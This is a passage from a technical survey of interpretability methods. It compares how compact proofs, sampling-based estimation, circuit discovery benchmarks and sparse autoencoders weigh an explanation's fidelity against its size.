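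This is why ARC, which funded the work, prefers its heuristic explanations, which estimate the errors instead of bounding them. Suppose 100 errors of size 0.1 are each equally likely to be positive or negative. In the worst case they add up to 10, but if they are independent, the total is typically around √100 × 0.1 = 1. If the correct answer leads by 5, a proof can't rule out a mistake, but the estimated chance of one is below 1 in a million.

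Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on the same type of model to estimate the average probability that the model gives to the right answer when all the numbers are different. The analysis roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms. According to ARC, the estimates were much closer to the true value than the proven bounds were. But an estimate can be too high, while a valid lower bound can't, and this matters if the purpose is to certify that a network is safe.

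### Proofs for other networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 small networks to combine two permutations of five objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. According to an earlier explanation, the coset account, each neuron responds the same way to every permutation in a set, such as all those that move one object to a particular place. The paper proposes a more detailed account, in which the network treats all correct answers alike, whichever two permutations it combines.

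Their checking program takes the network's parameters and an explanation, and works in four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on the margin by which the idealized network prefers the correct answer.
3. Find an upper bound on how far the real network's outputs differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than the difference.

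The result is a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the explanation is false, so nobody can raise the score by asserting a high accuracy. The second step also takes very little computing time under the new account, because the idealized network has the same margin on every input and a single run is enough.

The check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Its lower bound on accuracy was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% bound did not fit the explanation. Among the 55 networks without a known mismatch, the bound averaged 91.7%. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks.

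That zero doesn't show that the coset account is false. The account's claims about individual neurons held in all the networks, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound as only weak evidence against one. Experiments that intervened on activations were even less decisive here, because they gave similar results on a network for which the coset account could not be right.

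Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to derive them from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers at once. The proof carries an error bound from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between its inputs. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an early error could grow by a factor of 1,024. The researchers tried the method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

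Part of the new error comes from features that interact. The proof treats each MLP neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature supplied 30% of the neuron's total input from features. A training penalty on the other features raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With a somewhat stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full crosscoder, compared with 10% without the penalty. Penalizing interactions produced features that take less computation to reason about, although very strong penalties made the full reconstruction much worse.

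### Sampling as the standard

ARC's newer test accounts for computing time by comparing an estimate based on an explanation with random sampling that takes equally long. Sampling with N random inputs has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the network's output divided by N. If the variance is 1 and the explanation's estimate takes as long as 1,000 runs of the network, its mean squared error must be below 0.001 for it to be worth using. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses the name "matching sampling principle" for the conjecture that a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as sampling. ARC's 2026 overview gives a later version that requires this only on average over random networks of a given design.

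The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the network's structure. Without this condition, sampling would qualify. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but 100 test runs all give 1. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the output is nearly always 1. A mechanistic estimate for the untested inputs would stay at one half until someone found a structural reason for the pattern. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

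Structure helps most with rare events. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take on the order of a million.

The clearest success so far is on untrained networks, where Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimate the average output from the parameters alone. They proved that for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small error, their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons per layer. With 256 neurons per layer, it was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also estimated the probabilities of rare events, using about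 as many FLOPs as 5,695 runs of the network. The error was under 30% even for probabilities 100 times too small for that many samples to detect.

These figures count FLOPs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimize it for hardware. The method also relies on the parameters being random, and training introduces patterns that it does not track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several purely mathematical problems, again with random instances.

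### The AlgZoo models

ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks, in January 2026 to see how far this is from working on such networks. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family of models that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling |
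|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

For the smallest model, ARC showed that the answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ change between six regions of the plane. In four regions the model is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, so the model errs only when the numbers are almost the same. The predicted error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Calculating this rate takes a few operations, while estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

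ARC also scored this explanation by surprise accounting and got a total of about 40 bits. That plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the model, so ARC considers the model fully understood. Checking regions one by one would fail both tests on a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter model, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

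The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent. Others track the largest number with one entry left out, which gives the second largest when that entry is the maximum. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have dense connections, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis reaches more complex neurons.

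This gets no credit on ARC's test because it doesn't yet produce a good estimate of the model's accuracy, though many researchers would count it as substantial progress. Sampling is also hard to beat here, because with 10,000 random inputs the typical error in the estimated accuracy is √(0.953 × 0.047/10,000), or 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this model, and says that doing so for most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the parameters and averaging the squared error over many altered versions of the model.

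### What a price on computing time rewards

A charge for computing time favors explanations that use structure to skip work, such as the symmetry that let one run replace 14,400. A charge for length does not always favor them, as with the short program that specifies AlphaZero.

Charging for computing time also stops the whole-network hypothesis from scoring well. Using the whole network as the explanation means running it on every input (the brute-force proof) or on some of them (sampling). These are the baselines in the two tests, so the hypothesis gets no credit for its perfect fidelity. To get credit, an explanation has to take less computing time than the baseline or give a smaller error in the same time.

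Charging for computing time does not directly reward readability. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects that explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since an algorithm will use them. The charge penalizes a long explanation only if the algorithm spends time reading it, which is one reason ARC needs a separate cap on length. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

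Neither test counts the time spent finding the explanation, although finding it has been the main obstacle for the 432-parameter model. ARC has a second version of its principle that limits this time. A program would build the explanation while the network trains, under the same limits on computation as the training. If the search took as long as training, total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director gives the organization about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding such explanations automatically.

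## How do circuit researchers decide how large a circuit to accept?

Circuit researchers usually measure a circuit's size by counting edges or nodes, rather than bits or computing time. Neither count converts into fidelity, so they need another way to decide when a circuit is small enough. One early approach was to test separately for parts that the circuit doesn't need.

### Testing for surplus parts

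Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed the GPT-2 small circuit for completing a sentence with the right one of two names, which later researchers retested with other ablations. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Each head belongs to the circuit only at certain token positions, so the circuit makes up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. Wang and colleagues judged it by three criteria:

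- **Faithfulness:** the circuit does the task as well as the whole network.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains everything the network uses for the task.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing irrelevant to the task.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the last two tests. To test completeness, a researcher ablates random parts of the circuit and checks whether the circuit and the full network still behave alike. Suppose heads A and B can each do the task alone, and a circuit contains only A. The circuit is faithful, but it is incomplete, because ablating A disables it while the full network can still do the task with B. To test minimality, the researcher ablates random parts of the circuit and checks that its behavior changes significantly.

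Of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, only minimality penalizes size. A circuit consisting of the whole network is perfectly faithful. It is also complete, because ablating the same parts of the circuit and the network gives identical results. It fails minimality only if some of its parts don't matter for the task.

However, researchers have to decide how large a change is significant, and the test doesn't compare a part's contribution with how much it adds to the circuit's size. Mueller and colleagues add that earlier versions of the test required researchers to analyze the circuit by hand. Wang and colleagues' circuit did better than a simpler faithful circuit but failed the most demanding tests. The network also has backup heads that take over only when the usual ones are ablated, which makes a complete circuit harder to find.

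Mueller and colleagues caution against the simpler completeness check of ablating the whole circuit at once. Removing even part of the full circuit can easily ruin performance, so an incomplete circuit may pass this check.

### A price for each edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backward from the output:

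1. Take one edge into the current node and replace the signal it carries with the signal from another prompt.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the full network's predictions and those of the remaining graph.
3. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave it out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for every other edge into the node, then move to the next node back.

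The threshold works as a price per edge. Let D be the divergence of the remaining graph and E its number of edges, and define the penalized total

J = D + τ × E.

Removing an edge changes D by ΔD and lowers the second term by τ. The total therefore falls exactly when ΔD < τ, which is ACDC's rule. So ACDC removes an edge only if this improves a length-penalized score in which fidelity is −D and the trade-off weight is τ. At τ = 0.01, an edge stays only if removing it would raise the divergence D by at least 0.01.

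ACDC doesn't always find the best score, because it tries removing each edge only once, in a fixed order. Suppose one edge adds 2 to the margin for the correct answer and another subtracts 2. Removing either one changes the predictions considerably, so ACDC keeps both, although removing the pair would leave the predictions unchanged and improve the score by 2τ. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of the edges affected the result.

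The threshold doesn't limit the total error either. If each of 1,000 edges adds 0.001 to the divergence, ACDC removes them all at τ = 0.01, for a total divergence of 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead states that ACDC may remove an edge only if the total divergence from the full network stays below τ, which would let it remove only nine of the 1,000 edges. In this version, τ limits the total error instead of acting as a charge for each edge kept, so two papers with the same τ may have accepted very different amounts of error.

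In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues tried a range of values for the threshold τ rather than deriving a correct one, and compared the resulting circuits with ones from earlier work. That comparison is impossible for a task that nobody has studied. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also tries a range of values, and chooses among them by weighing the circuit's size against its faithfulness.

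### Fixing the size

Researchers can also give every circuit the same number of edges and compare faithfulness, so that no circuit scores higher just because it is larger. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses 5% of the model's edges, or about 1,600 in GPT-2 small, to test whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt also works on others.

The chosen size may be too small for any circuit to work. For one search method on GPT-2's name-completion task, the paper lists faithfulness values between −0.85 and 0.42. The lowest value belongs to a circuit that was found and tested on the same kind of prompt, sentences with three people. If all the circuits fail, ranking them gives only weak evidence about which one best describes the mechanism.

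*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates which subgraph of any given size best approximates the full model's output. In a variety of language models, a small subgraph made up mostly of early-layer nodes could reproduce the most likely next tokens. A subgraph large enough to predict those tokens may therefore be too small to reproduce the whole output distribution.

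### Fixing the loss

Gao and colleagues set a target loss and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. They study weight-sparse transformers, in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights are nonzero, on 20 tasks that each involve choosing between two continuations of a piece of Python code. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Their search gives each node an on-off switch, controlled by a number between −1 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize

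task loss + c × number of nodes switched on.

The constant c is a penalty per node. It starts at around 0.0001, and an automated tuner then adjusts it and seven other settings over 256 runs for each combination of model and task. After training, the researchers vary the number of nodes until the circuit just meets the target of 0.15.

The penalty therefore only guides the search. Researchers who start with different penalties could accept the same circuit, but changing the target would generally change which circuit they accept. The search penalizes nodes, although the paper reports circuit size in edges. Gao and colleagues would have preferred to remove edges directly, but removing nodes was computationally simpler.

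The reported size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest possible circuit, because a better search might find a smaller one. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits at every loss target with their switches than by ranking nodes by estimated importance. Their search still left in some nodes that hardly mattered, and they removed these by hand from the circuits they studied closely.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a faster search method that uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance instead of testing the edges one by one. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2–15%.

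The choice of ablation also affects how large a circuit must be to score well. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching activations from one prompt into the other leaves the name intact. A circuit can then score well without the part that copies the name to the end of the text. Replacing activations with their average over general training text removes the name, so the circuit must include that part. In early experiments, patching made good scores easier to reach, but the researchers found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

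To check that their circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, they ablated only the circuit's nodes, and performance fell severely. They also used one circuit to predict mistakes. It decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, and has 7 nodes and 4 edges:

1. A detector becomes active at each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the text so far, which gives an estimate of the nesting depth.
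3. A later head checks whether the estimate is high enough to call for two closing brackets.

If the model takes an average, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should have the opposite effect. Both predictions held for the model, and long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. These results support the explanation better than its small size does, because it predicted behavior on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

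But the count of 4 edges depends on manual simplification. The researchers dropped some redundant parts and rescaled two values to compensate, which their search algorithm couldn't do. They caution that rescaling can hide complexity if researchers use it freely. The circuit's main channels also have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

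*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights rather than circuits, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability.

### Keeping a share of the influence

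Researchers at Anthropic prune by influence instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain a model's response to one prompt at a time. They replace the model's MLP layers with sparse features and draw an attribution graph, in which each edge shows how much one feature directly adds to another or to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph in four steps:

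1. Take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same node, so that every node's inputs sum to 1.
2. Calculate each node's influence by multiplying the shares along every path from it to the output and adding up the results.
3. Keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence.
4. Rank the edges between these nodes in a similar way, and keep about 98% of the remaining influence.

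If A is the matrix of shares from the first step, the sum over all paths is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the output receives +6 from feature P and −4 from feature Q. P gets all its input from R, Q gets half from R and half from S, and neither R nor S has any inputs. P's influence is 0.6 and Q's is 0.4. R's is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and S's is 0.2. The total is 2.0, and R and P account for 70% of it. Adding Q would bring this to 90%, so pruning the graph with a limit of 80% keeps only R and P. This leaves out Q, even though Q lowers the output by two thirds as much as P raises it.

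Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to study. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, but that can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The documentation for an open-source version of the method, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists the same thresholds, 0.8 and 0.98, as its defaults.

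Researchers calculate the 80% of influence kept from the graph alone, without ablating the discarded nodes to see how much of the behavior survives, so it is not equivalent to a faithfulness of 0.8. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted and actual effects on other features. Influence is therefore a reasonable way to rank features, but it doesn't measure how well the pruned graph works on its own. The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why information moves from one token to another, and no influence threshold can reveal that omission.

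### Averaging over all sizes

Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark avoids choosing a size by scoring each search method over the whole range. It covers name completion, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, and uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If k is the proportion of edges in a circuit and f(k) is its faithfulness, the two scores are

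CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. The researchers measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and join the points with straight lines.

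As a control, they also build circuits of each size from randomly chosen edges to measure how much faithfulness comes from size alone. The table gives CMD on the name-completion task.

| How the method chooses parts | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Estimating edge effects from one gradient (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
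| Averaging several gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The same for neurons instead of edges | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Similarity between connected components | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

A version of EAP-IG performed best on average across the benchmark. Patching each edge separately measures effects that EAP-IG only estimates, yet it did much worse on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. The similarity-based method did worse than random edges on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, which would be hard to notice without the random control. Researchers can't use this control to choose a circuit's size, however, because a small circuit and a much larger one can both beat their random counterparts.

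The poor scores for neurons probably reflect the benchmark's rule for converting nodes and neurons to edges. As a formula, this weighted edge count is

size = Σ (share of the sending component's neurons that are in the circuit),

where the sum runs over all the edges in the circuit. Consider an attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Its output goes to the MLP in its own layer, to 36 head inputs and one MLP in each of the 11 later layers, and to the final output. That makes 1 + 37 × 11 + 1 = 409 edges, or 1.3% of the network's 32,491. Including this one head would exceed the limit at the four smallest sizes, even if only one of its connections mattered. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues let the node-based methods select individual neurons, but a neuron still brings a fraction of every outgoing edge. Under a count of nodes, the whole head would add only one unit.

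Averaging over sizes also weights them unequally. The integral runs over the proportion of edges on a linear scale, so the range from 50% to 100% gets half the weight. With the ten measured sizes, the 50% circuit has a weight of 0.40, while all the circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of 0.07.

A method whose circuits have zero faithfulness up to 50% of the edges, followed by a straight rise to 1, has a CMD of

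0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Random circuits score about the same. The rise in the second half comes only from drawing a line to the full network, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition.

The linear scale can also hide large differences between small circuits. Suppose three methods produce these results:

- Method A has zero faithfulness below 1% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from there on. Its CMD is about 0.01.
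- Method B has zero faithfulness below 5% and perfect faithfulness from there on. Its CMD is about 0.03.
- Method C is perfect at every size except 50%, where its faithfulness is 0.9. Its CMD is 0.04.

In GPT-2 small, method A needs about 325 edges and method B about 1,625, but their scores differ by at most 0.03. Method C finds a perfect circuit with 32 edges but ranks last because of a small error in a circuit of 16,000 edges, which is too large to read in practice. A failure limited to very small circuits would barely affect a MIB score, which may help explain why EAP-IG did well on MIB but poorly against ACDC in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, although the two papers also use different models and measures.

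### A comparison that depends on the target

The choice of circuit size can reverse a comparison between two networks. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens. The standard copy had ordinary training. For the robust copy, half of the training loss came from inputs altered to increase the model's error. Both copies still chose the right name on more than 99% of name-completion prompts.

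Elimadi then used EAP-IG to find circuits of increasing size and recorded the first size that reached each faithfulness target.

| Faithfulness target | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a 70% threshold, the standard model has the smaller circuit. The two models tie at 80% and 85%, and at 95% the robust model needs an eighth as many edges as the standard model. The standard model reaches 0.87 with 1,000 edges but only 0.91 with 8,000, while the robust model reaches 0.91 with 1,000 edges and 0.97 with 2,000.

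The results at the 90% and 95% targets are much stronger evidence than the one at 70%. At both higher targets, all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks needed fewer edges than the standard model, and so did a robust model trained on different text. But at 70%, one of the four tied with the standard model, and the robust model trained on different text still needed fewer edges. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit and so treats the 70% result as a comparison of partial subgraphs.

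The eightfold difference at 95% also depends on using the smallest tested circuit that meets the target. The robust model's faithfulness falls from 0.97 with 2,000 edges to 0.92 with 4,000, then rises to 0.98 with 8,000. If every larger circuit also had to meet the target, the difference would be twofold, with the robust model needing 8,000 edges and the standard model still needing 16,000. The sizes are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain values. A result of 1,000 edges means the target was first met somewhere above 512 edges and no higher than 1,000.

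A length-penalized score reverses in the same way. The standard model has a faithfulness of 0.73 with 512 edges, and the robust model has 0.91 with 1,000. These two circuits tie when

0.73 − 512w = 0.91 − 1,000w,

which gives w = 0.18/488, or about 0.00037 per edge. Above this price, the standard model's best circuit has the higher score, until the price reaches about 0.0014 and the empty circuit beats both. Below 0.00037, the robust model's best circuit scores higher, unless the price is so low that the full network wins for both models and they tie.

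Elimadi also reports the area under each faithfulness curve, where the standard model does better, 0.87 to 0.60. The area is measured on a logarithmic scale for the number of edges, so a perfect method would score about 10.4 rather than 1. Circuits with fewer than 128 edges take up 47% of that scale, and most of them have negative faithfulness, so the area depends heavily on circuits that don't work.

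On a linear scale like MIB's, Elimadi's published values give areas of 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one, reversing their order on the logarithmic scale. The linear scale gives half its weight to circuits too large to read, while the logarithmic scale gives nearly half to circuits too small to do the task.

### What a paper should report

A paper should give faithfulness at each size it tested, as Elimadi does, so that readers can apply their own target or penalty for size. If it also gives the area under the faithfulness curve, it should name the scale. It should give sizes as counts in a stated unit, along with the total for the network, because readers can learn little from "5% of the edges" unless they know how the researchers drew the graph.

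Researchers who accept one circuit should explain in their paper how they chose its size. If they used a threshold such as τ, they should state the rule and the final circuit's total error. They should name the search and ablation methods and describe any parts they removed or rescaled by hand, since all of these can change the size. Comparing the circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether it does better than size alone would explain, and ablating the circuit while keeping the rest of the network tests whether the network needs it.

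Authors should choose the target before they see which explanation or model it favors. Elimadi took a similar precaution by choosing the search method, EAP-IG, before comparing the standard and robust models.

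## How is the trade-off set when activations or weights are decomposed?

A circuit researcher selects from components the network already has. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decompositions produce their own components through training, so the researcher has to set the balance between fidelity and size before training. Changing that balance changes both what the components are and how many an explanation needs.

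### Sparse autoencoders: a penalty or a fixed count

The standard training loss, as given in *SAEBench*, is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, λ is the trade-off weight and h lists the strength of every feature. These strengths are zero or positive, and ‖h‖₁ is their sum.

With λ = 0, the autoencoder could copy its input. An activation vector in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. A dictionary of 1,536 features could give each number two features, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, and reconstruct every activation perfectly. About 768 features would then be active on every token, and they would be no easier to interpret than the original numbers.

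The penalty uses the sum of the strengths because L0 changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. But penalizing the sum also shrinks the features that remain. Suppose a feature should have strength a, its dictionary vector has length 1, and h is the strength it gets. The loss is then (a − h)² + λh, which is lowest at h = a − λ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature that should have strength 3 gets 2.5, and one that should have 0.4 gets 0. Raising λ removes more weak features but shrinks the rest further. Training also has to keep the dictionary vectors at a fixed length. Otherwise, doubling a vector and halving its strength would halve its penalty without changing the reconstruction.

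TopK autoencoders keep the k strongest features on each token and set the others to zero, which fixes L0 at k without the penalty. BatchTopK autoencoders apply the limit to a whole batch. With k = 32 and 1,000 tokens, they keep the 32,000 strongest values, so a complicated token can use more than 32 features and a simple one fewer.

A researcher who prefers a penalty can still aim for a particular L0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, uses a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches its target. The targets range from 15 to 45. In both approaches, the researcher chooses the number of active features instead of λ. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that a bad choice can distort the features.

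A statistical model of the activations could in principle supply the price. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) assumes that each feature is active with probability π, that an active feature is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range, and that the activations contain random noise of variance σ². The most probable explanation then minimizes half the squared error plus λ for each active feature, where

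λ = σ² ln(V(1 − π)/π)

and V is the size of the range. If the values run from −5 to 5, λ is 4.5σ² for features that are active 10% of the time and 6.9σ² for features that are active 1% of the time. A rarer feature has to remove more error to earn its place. But nobody knows σ² or π for a real network, and two of the paper's three autoencoder designs fix the count instead.

### What curves of fidelity against L0 leave out

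Autoencoders with more active features (a higher L0) usually reconstruct better, so when two autoencoders differ in L0, a difference in their scores may reflect only that. *SAEBench* recommends training several autoencoders with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Researchers then plot loss recovered against L0 and look for a method whose whole curve is higher, so they don't have to choose how much weight to give L0. *SAEBench* covers more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000.

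These curves don't show the size of the dictionary. With unlimited features, an autoencoder could have a separate one for every activation vector. L0 would be 1 and the reconstruction perfect, but the dictionary would only list the data. Ordinary comparisons have a milder form of this problem. Dictionaries of 4,000 and 65,000 features would occupy the same point on the plot if both had an L0 of 50 and recovered the same loss. But it takes about 12 bits to identify a feature in the smaller dictionary and 16 in the larger, so the larger one needs about 200 more bits per token, and someone would have to interpret 61,000 more features. L0 also ignores how complicated each feature is.

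*SAEBench* calls the curve necessary but not sufficient. Its best evidence comes from Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries so that the first features also work as a small dictionary. They reconstruct slightly worse than other designs at a given L0, so someone choosing by the curve would reject them, but they did best on five of the benchmark's eight measures. One of these is whether a researcher can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing the language it associates with Paris.

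### Counting the dictionary in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed replacing L0 with a description length. They imagine sending a network's activations to someone else by transmitting the active features on each token, plus the dictionary once. Ignoring the dictionary, whose cost per token becomes small for a large dataset, the number of bits per token is at most about

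L0 × (B + log₂ D).

D is the number of features in the dictionary, so log₂ D bits identify an active feature, and B is the number of bits needed to state its strength.

Their worked example uses a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength. They compare it with two extremes. One sends all 768 activations directly. The other has a separate dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

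| Description | L0 | Dictionary entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| Autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry per text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last figure follows from the formula, since log₂(50,257¹²⁸) is 1,999 and 1,999 + 7 = 2,006. The paper gives 13,993, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way. The comparison favors it, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two are exact. But leaving out the dictionary greatly favors the sparse extreme, whose dictionary would have about 10⁶⁰² entries, too many to write down.

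Under the formula, doubling the dictionary size D adds one bit for each active feature. For this autoencoder, going from 25,000 to 50,000 features is worthwhile only if L0 falls from 65 to about 62 without any loss of fidelity.

The score doesn't set a price on fidelity, which the researcher has to fix in advance:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error, measured either in the reconstruction or in the model's loss.
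2. Train autoencoders of various sizes and sparsities that stay within it.
3. Round the feature strengths as coarsely as the limit allows.
4. Calculate the bits for each autoencoder from how often each feature takes each value.
5. Choose the autoencoder with the fewest.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but pen strokes are easy to recognize, and the features of a language model are much harder to check by eye.

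Minimizing description length and minimizing L0 can also lead to different choices about whether to add a feature. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens. An autoencoder could add a third feature for tokens that have both, and keep the first two for tokens that have only one. This always lowers L0, but it lowers the description length only if A and B occur together often enough. If they are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens, and the third feature lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, L0 falls to 0.12 and the description length falls to 0.685 bits per token.

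The method takes a lot of compute because it requires training many autoencoders and keeping only one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest including description length in the training loss, but they didn't try it.

Description length has had limited adoption. Ayonrinde also co-wrote *SAEBench*, but description length is not one of its eight measures. The clearest successor is *Structuring Sparsity*, which studies the image model DINOv3. Its dictionaries consist of blocks of b directions that switch on together, so an ordinary autoencoder is the case b = 1. Reconstruction improves with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks, so reconstruction alone can't show which block size is best. The paper instead adds up the bits needed to describe which blocks are active, the values inside them, the remaining error, and each token's share of the dictionary.

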